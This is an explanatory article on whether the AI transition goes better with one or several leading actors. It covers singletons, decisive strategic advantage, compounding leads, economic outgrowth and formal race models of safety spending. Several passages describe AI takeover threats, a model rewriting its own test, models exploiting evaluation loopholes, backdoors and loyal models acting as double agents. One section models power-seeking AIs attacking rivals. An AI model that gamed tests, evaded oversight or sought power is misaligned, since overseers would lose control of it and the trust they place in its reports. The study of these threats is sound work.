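# Unipolar versus multipolar paths through the AI transition

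## What "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean for AI

The debate over unipolar and multipolar paths through the AI transition is about who should hold power while artificial intelligence becomes far more capable. Some people expect the transition to go better if a single company, state or coalition leads it. Others prefer that several developers and states stay roughly level, so that none can dictate to the rest. Many positions lie in between, and part of the disagreement arises because writers use the same words for different things.

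The AI transition is the period in which AI reaches and then passes human ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all of it. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort published expert opinion on the transition's outcome into three camps. One expects the first actor with superintelligence to dominate everyone else, another expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and the third expects AI to take over much of the work people now do while leaving the economy and the system of separate states recognisable. If the third camp is right, the number of leading actors matters much less, because no lead in AI would allow one actor to rule the others.

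These arguments often involve compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Compute is expensive and sits in particular places, so companies can hoard it and governments can restrict it. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bet that computing power will remain important. The cost of compute is one reason there are few frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability.

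### Polarity among AI systems, companies and states

Polarity is the number of actors that hold comparable top-level power. The term comes from international relations, where scholars count states. They usually call the Cold War bipolar, because the United States and the Soviet Union stood above everyone else, and the 1990s unipolar. A system with three or more comparable powers is multipolar. Writers on AI often use "multipolar" more loosely. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. That description would also fit a world of two rival powers.

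In AI, "unipolar" and "multipolar" can describe companies and AI systems as well as states, and the world can be unipolar by one count and multipolar by another. If one company builds a model far ahead of any other, the world is unipolar among companies and AI systems, but it still contains many states, and the company is based in one of them. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that this state's government starts with far more hard power than the company, can monitor what the company does, and can take control of it by force or threat once the company looks dangerous. A company far ahead of its competitors is therefore still far from ruling the world.

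*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario of the reverse case, several companies inside one dominant state. In this scenario, called "Big AI", three American companies hold roughly 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. Export restrictions on chips hold China back, and Europe trails by a year or more. The companies are multipolar, while the states are close to unipolar as far as AI is concerned. In one of the scenario's two endings, the companies threaten to withdraw their services from the European Union, and the EU waters down its rules because European businesses cannot work without those services. The companies have no army, so whether they count as top-level powers depends on what kind of power one means.

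AI systems are harder to count than companies or states. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, which behave like a single actor if they share aims and coordinate, but not if each does the work of a different customer. Models from competing companies might also cooperate against the people who run them. The number of developers therefore does not determine the number of AI actors, and "a multipolar world" means little unless it is clear whether AI systems, companies or states are multipolar.

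### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The extreme case of unipolarity is a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it would have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, since it cannot stop a great power from defying it. Even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

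A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also includes arrangements with no central government. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, the cultures together would count as one agency. A moral code could also be a singleton if its instructions were detailed enough to steer the behaviour of the whole world. Such a code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had adopted it and could detect and punish cheating, the hold-outs would do better by joining, and the code would spread to everyone.

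A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Like a liberal democracy, it could contain millions of people with conflicting goals, with its inhabitants or their representatives deciding what it does. In Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. They could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races, while a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation.

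Other writers define "singleton" more narrowly. *Paths to singleton*, a conceptual outline of how an AI transition might end, reserves the word for a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might confer dominance, describes a singleton as a permanent world government. Bostrom's definition doesn't require permanence, though he thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. That would be a case of lock-in, in which an arrangement of power or values becomes practically impossible to change.

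A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination" if it chooses. Bostrom introduced the phrase in *Superintelligence*, and Mateusz quotes his definition in *counter considerations on ai arms races*. An actor could have this ability and never create a singleton, which is an arrangement of the world.

The closest historical analogue is the early Cold War. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll, and the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* concludes from cases like this that the definition of decisive strategic advantage should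 include willingness to use it, since a weapon its owner would never use gives no dominance. A germ that killed 99% of humanity might look usable to a terrorist group but would be unthinkable for a democracy. Considering willingness does help predict behaviour. But one of the main questions about a leading AI project is what it would do with an advantage it was free to use or leave alone, and a definition that includes willingness already assumes the answer.

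### The path and the end state

Polarity can describe either the path through the AI transition or the end state that follows. The path's polarity is the number of comparable actors while the technology is still advancing and nobody's position is secure. The end state's polarity is the number that remain once matters settle. Discussions often confuse the two, treating support for one leading project as support for permanent rule by that project. Either kind of path can lead to either kind of end state, and most of the examples come from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay made up largely of short illustrative stories about states.

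In the most familiar story, a state with nuclear weapons builds superintelligence in secret, gains a decisive strategic advantage and makes whatever demands it likes of other countries, so the actor that leads also ends up in charge. In another story, the leading state also wins this way, but its government then uses the AI to distribute power more equally, gives up its own power and offers all people roughly equal input into the future. Forethought considers a similar possibility, in which the first project hands power back, for example by publishing its models, and stresses that this would be the project's own choice. A leader can also lose its position without choosing to, as the United States did when Soviet bombers and missiles ended its nuclear monopoly and left two comparable powers.

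Rivals who start out evenly matched may stay that way. The essay describes a scenario in which leading nations hold each other back by threatening sabotage, so that none gains a decisive advantage, until they agree on a treaty. AI systems whose compliance everyone can verify then enforce it, and no state can conquer the others. But a balanced start can also end with a single authority. One rival may pull ahead late. In another scenario, other powers discover a secret project but accept token concessions, and the project uses the extra months to finish its work and defeat them. Bostrom describes a more peaceful route, in which support for a common authority grows as global coordination problems become harder to ignore. A catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he calls the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both followed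 world wars.

Some arrangements are hard to classify. Suppose the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into one jointly run data centre, inspect each other for secret projects, and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies this as multipolar, because no nation has an advantage over the rest. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers a similar case, an enforceable treaty that sets up a "CERN for AI" (after the physics laboratory that European states run together), and concludes that the leaders of the participating countries would collectively hold a decisive strategic advantage. Both descriptions are right, because there are several states but only one project. If the joint authority could stop any member from leaving and competing, it would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

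The polarity of the end state does not determine whether it is a good place to live. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues give each of their scenarios two endings. Their "Diplomacy" scenario begins with governments cooperating after an alarming AI incident. In one ending, a global licensing system makes AI safe and widely beneficial, although a few licensed firms corner the market. In the other, trust erodes and AI safety becomes a new source of conflict between the great powers.

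### Three dangers

People arguing about polarity mostly compare three ways the transition could go badly wrong: AI takeover, power grabs and war between powers. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists versions of all three, along with less extreme problems such as economic decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly.

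An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In a small example from the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, a model given a hard programming problem during training rewrites the test that checks its answer instead of solving the problem. The same tendency would be far more serious in a system that could outplan its overseers. Testing may not reveal it in time, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. "Loss of control" is a wider term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers usually tie it to misalignment, although people could lose control in many other ways. Amadori and colleagues describe a gradual loss, in which organisations delegate more and more decisions to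 AI because they fear falling behind competitors that do, until human oversight has worn away.

In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to take control illegitimately. The AI may be doing exactly what its operators want, so solving misalignment does not remove the danger and may make the AI a more reliable tool. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could subvert any existing political or military authority. That person could be a head of state or chief executive, but could also be an engineer or outside hacker who inserted a backdoor, a hidden means of commanding the system.

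War between powers is the remaining danger. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Mateusz adds that the belief does not have to be true. Two states could race for an advantage that turns out to be unreachable, arm themselves with AI along the way, and end up in something like the Cold War's nuclear stand-off, with neither able to win and both worse off than before.

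Changing the number of actors can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another. Which actors to count also depends on the danger. A war needs at least two armed powers, but a power grab can happen inside one company, and misaligned AI could take over a world with one developer or with ten.

### Who leads in late 2026

Among companies, the leaders at the end of 2026 are American, and observers disagree about how many there are. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh gives their models the same score and values each company at about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic is somewhat ahead in annualized revenue ($81 billion against about $70 billion) and in commitments to buy compute ($895 billion against $750 billion). Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, a commentary written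 after Anthropic went public, also counts two leaders. But Pejic sees OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last), and so appears to mean Google as the other leader.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. By that description, the world has many capable AI companies but only two leading AI states.

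## How a lead in AI could turn into dominance

The leading AI companies are close together, and a lead of a few months looks like a weak basis for dominating anyone. People who worry about such leads expect AI progress to speed up so much that a few months would amount to a much larger gap in capability.

### Why the same lead could grow

The speed-up would come from AI doing the research that improves AI. A developer's progress now depends on its human researchers and the compute they have for experiments. Once AI systems can do most of the researchers' work, the developer can run as many of them as its chips allow, day and night. These systems would find better training methods, which would produce more capable AI researchers, and the cycle would repeat. Rapid progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion.

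Suppose capability were a single quantity that doubles once a year, and one developer is three months ahead of another. Three months is a quarter of a doubling, so the leader's system is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable. Now suppose automated research cuts the doubling time to one month. Three months then contain three doublings, and the leader's system is 2^3 = 8 times as capable, even though the follower is speeding up along the same path three months later.

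The eightfold gap lasts only as long as the fast period. If research runs into limits and capability goes back to doubling once a year, the gap between the leader and a follower on the same path shrinks back to 19%. A leader who wants lasting dominance therefore has to use the advantage while it exists. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats it as implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage in turn without one of them using it to entrench itself.

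Estimates of real speeds are less extreme but support the same conclusion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that AI software now improves as fast as if developers' compute doubled every six months. Automating AI research might make this three to six times faster, with a doubling every one to two months. A developer with a three-month lead would then be at 2.8 to 8 times the follower's level, up from about 1.4 times.

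*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes an example from Bostrom in which a project takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The project reaches a "crossover point" after nine months, and from then on the system's own work drives most of its improvement. A project with a six-month lead would therefore reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover point.

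### A leading company and its government

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a government could lose control of a leading company. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud, propaganda and flying armed drones, governments will need AI to defend against AI. This works while several developers offer systems of similar strength, and Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But a company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers might soon have systems that neither human institutions nor its competitors' AI could resist, so governments could defend themselves adequately only by using that company's own AI.

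The company could then gain power over the state in two ways, neither of which requires a misaligned AI. If it sold its systems, the police and the military would come to depend on them, and a model trained to be loyal to the chief executive would act like a double agent throughout the government. If it kept them to itself, it could use a huge superhuman workforce to design weapons that threaten even the US military.

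The argument depends on timing, because a government that notices early can take control of the company before becoming dependent on it. Linch, a commenter on the essay, considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely, with the executive branch gaining great influence over what frontier AI systems aim at. The state would then take over the company's lead. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to put the law ahead of the company's orders. An outside body would need to check compliance. Keeping several companies level would be another safeguard, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to engineer and would leave less time for safety work.

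### Factories, energy and nuclear weapons

Superior software gives an actor a decisive strategic advantage only if the actor can turn it into control over the physical world. An AI system can design a weapon in days, but building it requires a factory, power and materials. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for semiconductor plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Superhuman planning and better robots might shorten these times, but the leader still has to start with existing machines, most of which other people own.

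Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) includes a rough calculation for a single company. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company has a monopoly on frontier AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its machines could build copies of themselves fast enough to double in value every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. A later addition raises the company's estimated chances somewhat, because a software intelligence explosion would already have taken its AI well past AGI. But its government would have strong reason to intervene, since industry on that scale could produce arms.

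Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle when the rival is a state. A nuclear power can deter an attack without matching the leader's AI or factories, as long as enough of its warheads could survive a first strike and reach the leader's cities. The leader would have to find or disable nearly all of them, including those on submarines, or intercept them in flight. AI might make this possible by improving sensors or breaking into command systems, but the leader could never rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. A leader that doubted it would succeed couldn't safely use its advantage. Nuclear weapons offer less protection against a leader that grows much richer.

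### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes. Forethought argues that AGI could change this, because an economy could turn its output into more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output and then more workers. The larger the economy became, the faster it would grow, so a leading country could pull further ahead. Most economists, however, do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

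In Forethought's illustration, a country's output after time t is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is therefore proportional to output. If two economies start with outputs of 3 and 2, the second has reached only 5 by the time the first has grown tenfold to 30, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6. The leader's share of the total eventually approaches 100%.

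Trade makes it harder for a country that leads in AI to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. But if output is doubling every year or faster, the leader might accept a temporary loss.

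A more serious objection is that followers can copy technologies the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and their AI systems would end up showing foreign firms how to build the new machines. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that make the country richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies extending their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the American government might also try. A country that got far ahead could make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming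 energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

Sytsma examines the same problem with a model of two blocs, a leader and a follower, which can differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap can widen the others, because using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it, better AI raises income, and higher income pays for more chips. In 4,000 simulated runs, Sytsma gave the leader an initial advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drew the other parameters at random from wide ranges.

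The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of runs, regardless of how long the initial advantage lasted, but a longer advantage made the remaining cases more extreme. With a three-month advantage, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With a 24-month advantage, it did so in 58% to 62%. These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, several of which are not based on data, and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

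In the simulations, a lead could last even without an intelligence explosion. In some runs, any gap in AI quality would have shrunk on its own, but the blocs still diverged because the leader learned from use and reinvested its income. Followers could often delay or avoid this kind of divergence by acting early, but they had much less success once an intelligence explosion was under way.

### What helps rivals catch up

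A follower in AI can shorten its own research in several ways. It can steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model itself. It can learn from what the leader publishes. Forethought points out that when OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, just publishing a chart of its performance against computing power made similar systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copied and improved on American training techniques for its own reasoning model, R1. If the leader sells access to its AI, a rival can train its own model on the answers. If a company releases an open-weight model, anyone, including its rivals, can download and modify it.

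These routes for catching up may be too slow during an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the online discussion of Forethought's analysis, argues that leaks and spying happen at human pace while the leader would be advancing far faster, and that a leader deep into the explosion would be much harder to hack. The objection is strong for spying and published papers but weaker for training on a model's answers, which a rival can automate. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best systems private, but it then gives up the revenue from selling them.

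Compute can help or hinder the leader. Automated researchers need chips for their experiments, so a shortage slows the cycle of improvement, and rivals with their own chips can keep working. But the leader can attract investment with its better products and buy up most of the chip supply.

Some people think AI development will end up in a single project whatever anyone prefers, so it would be best to design that project well now. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes each of the usual reasons for expecting a single project. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. Governments will want to be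 involved for national security reasons, but they can use defence contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

The remaining reason is that automated research might give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought takes this risk seriously but believes outside oversight and forced sharing could make it very small. For example, the government could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Forethought concludes that centralisation is plausible but not inevitable.

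The argument about revenue depends on customers paying for the second-best system. They might if it is 19% behind, but an eightfold gap could drive the second company out of the market. Antitrust cases also tend to take years, which may be too slow if an intelligence explosion takes months. Revenue and antitrust law therefore give more reason to expect several companies before AI research is automated than after. Once it is automated, the survival of several projects would depend more on rules that governments had already put in place.

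### When one AI system could defeat the others

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider polarity among AI systems. They suppose that several AIs seek power, improve themselves and act on their own. The leading AI has a reason to disable the others before they can interfere with its plans, and each later AI has a reason to prepare a defence. Their basic model contains four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence.
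- Lag time is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is what the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time is what the follower needs to put a working defence in place.

The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff and its defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so a single AI remains if

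attack time < lag time + defence time.

The follower has to be enough quicker than the leader to make up for the lag. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, a single surviving AI is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the probability is about 0.3%. Someone who is fairly confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days should put the probability of a single surviving AI at 92% or more.

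The cancellation seems to conflict with Bostrom's argument that the shape of the takeoff matters. They differ because timing alone decides the outcome in this model, however much more capable the attacker is. Fast progress can still matter by shortening the attack. For example, several AIs survive if an attack takes a year, the lag is three months and a defence takes one month, but only one survives if better AI cuts the attack time to a week.

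Attack and defence times are hard to estimate. Cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. With much larger budgets, the defender may find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage can shift to the defender.

A second version of the model lets each AI decide whether to act. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

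p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the follower alone is worth 50, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader attacks if its chance of winning is above 50%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −400, the chance has to be above 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will nearly always attack unless failure would be very bad for it, and that the follower will nearly always defend, because permanent defeat is much worse than defending unnecessarily. These conclusions change little if either AI can attack or defend. The follower's attack works only if its lag behind the leader plus the time it needs to attack is shorter than the time the leader needs to defend.

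The prediction shifts towards several AIs surviving when there are many of them and none knows its rank. An AI that might be behind has a lower chance of winning and a higher chance of being attacked, so defence becomes more attractive. An attacker with many rivals also has to beat them all and divide its resources between the attacks.

All these versions assume the AIs don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that AIs would hide their strength, and that a leader would still gain from attacking after the follower had made concessions. If AIs could make binding agreements, or had much to gain from trade, several might survive where the inequality predicts only one. The models also leave out people and states. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, so an AI that beat every other AI might still face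 armed governments.

### The gaps in late 2026

Lag is the only quantity in these arguments that researchers can already measure, at least for released models. The lag among companies is small. Cotra estimates it at a few months, and Parekh's equal scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with that.

The gap between the United States and China is larger, and its size depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the leading American models on this scale by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

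Epoch has also compared open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with closed models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The method may explain part of the mismatch. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that because companies release models in jumps, the estimate depends on whether one compares a model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a fitted trend line.

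Comparisons in percentages make the gap look smaller still. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Bloomberg's record low in June is more than twice Stanford's March figure, so the two must be using different scales. A 3% lead in a benchmark score doesn't mean that the leader is 3% more useful or more dangerous.

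The Chinese model Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows how much the size of a lead depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, in a broad ranking of text models, while costing 40% less. But British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Hacking ability is the more relevant measure of whether a lead might become decisive.

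Public scores also leave out the systems a company keeps for its own use, which are central to Cotra's worry. They do not show whether a follower could keep going alone or depends on copying the leader. A follower that depends on copying could fall behind quickly if the leader stopped selling access and publishing its methods. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, a lag of four to eight months would guarantee the leader's victory if an attack took days, but could matter very little if it took years.

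## How the number of developers affects racing and spending on safety

If a small lead in AI can grow into dominance, developers have a reason to take risks to get one. Testing a model, securing it and checking it for misalignment take staff and chips that could otherwise make it more capable, so caution slows a company down. Racing means giving up safety for speed because a rival may get there first. Many people expect more developers to mean more racing, so they prefer a transition with few of them. Formal models of races often support this expectation, but in several of them, how close the leaders are to each other matters more than how many developers there are.

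### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI runs.

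A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum skill µ, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can rarely win that way when µ is large.

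Suppose that µ is 2, enmity is 1, and three teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth s, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so the expected gain is 0.005 × s. The cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in three, so the expected loss is about 0.0033. The gain is larger than the loss when s is above 2/3. All three teams therefore settle at s = 2/3, where none can gain by changing its choice alone, and the chance of disaster is 33%.

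With two teams, each wins half the time, so the expected loss from the same cut is 0.005 and both choose full safety. With five teams, the expected loss falls to 0.002 and safety falls to 0.4. In general, n teams choose s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. An extra team makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while cutting corners still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

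Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
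| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and if capability matters enough, a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

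Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by cutting corners on safety. But when enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

### Close races and frustrated laggards

When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its precautions based on its gap over the runner-up. If it took more precautions than the gap divided by the enmity e, the runner-up would find it worth the risk to take fewer and overtake it. At enmity 1, two equally capable teams therefore take no precautions, while a race among ten teams is completely safe if the leader is ahead by 1 or more. Extra teams add danger here only because they make a narrow lead more likely. With µ = 2, the average gap between the top two teams shrinks from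 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

This result assumes that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its race between two states, a state's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores multiplied by m, the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins about 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. As m becomes extremely large, the model approaches the earlier one.

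More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. States that can see each other's capabilities relax if they are far apart and race hard if they are close. The first effect on risk is larger unless the race is very decisive, so public information about capabilities is normally safer than private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6.

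States can also race because they mistakenly believe a rival is ahead. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 to its own 40.

Another version of the model assumes that a loser in the race can also cause a disaster. This fits AI better than the original assumption, because several developers run powerful systems at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then take fewer precautions, because each only partly controls the shared risk. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's choice counted.

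A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait while they learn to use a technology safely. In each period, a state can use its most powerful version, use a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. A state that is behind can still win by using its most powerful version despite the risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and a clear leader makes the race safer. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, the laggard takes the risk. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance at less risk.

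The United States and China may fit the dangerous case, since Chinese developers are only months behind and the two governments distrust each other. The safest number of leaders also varies in the three-player version of the model. Depending on enmity and on how good the laggards' technology is, the safest arrangement can be one leader with two laggards, two leaders with one laggard, or a three-way tie.

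Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and using the most powerful version carries a risk of just over 20%, so neither state uses it. If research lowers that risk to just under 17%, both states use it at every stage, and the total chance of disaster goes up.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. Companies with boards, lawyers and customers may behave differently from people playing a game.

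### Recent models of AI companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the companies when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, its expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a company that stays out of the race still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

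Extra resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they increase the danger only when the number of companies is above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Governments that restrict access to compute could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows companies through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute goes to making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk)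 by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the total value at stake, and κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it.

With three companies, the threshold is 8.3% a month, and the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. A rule binding all the companies would set it at 0.25%, since the prize goes to one of them whatever the common speed. The number of companies has a dramatic effect:

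| Companies | Threshold per month | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

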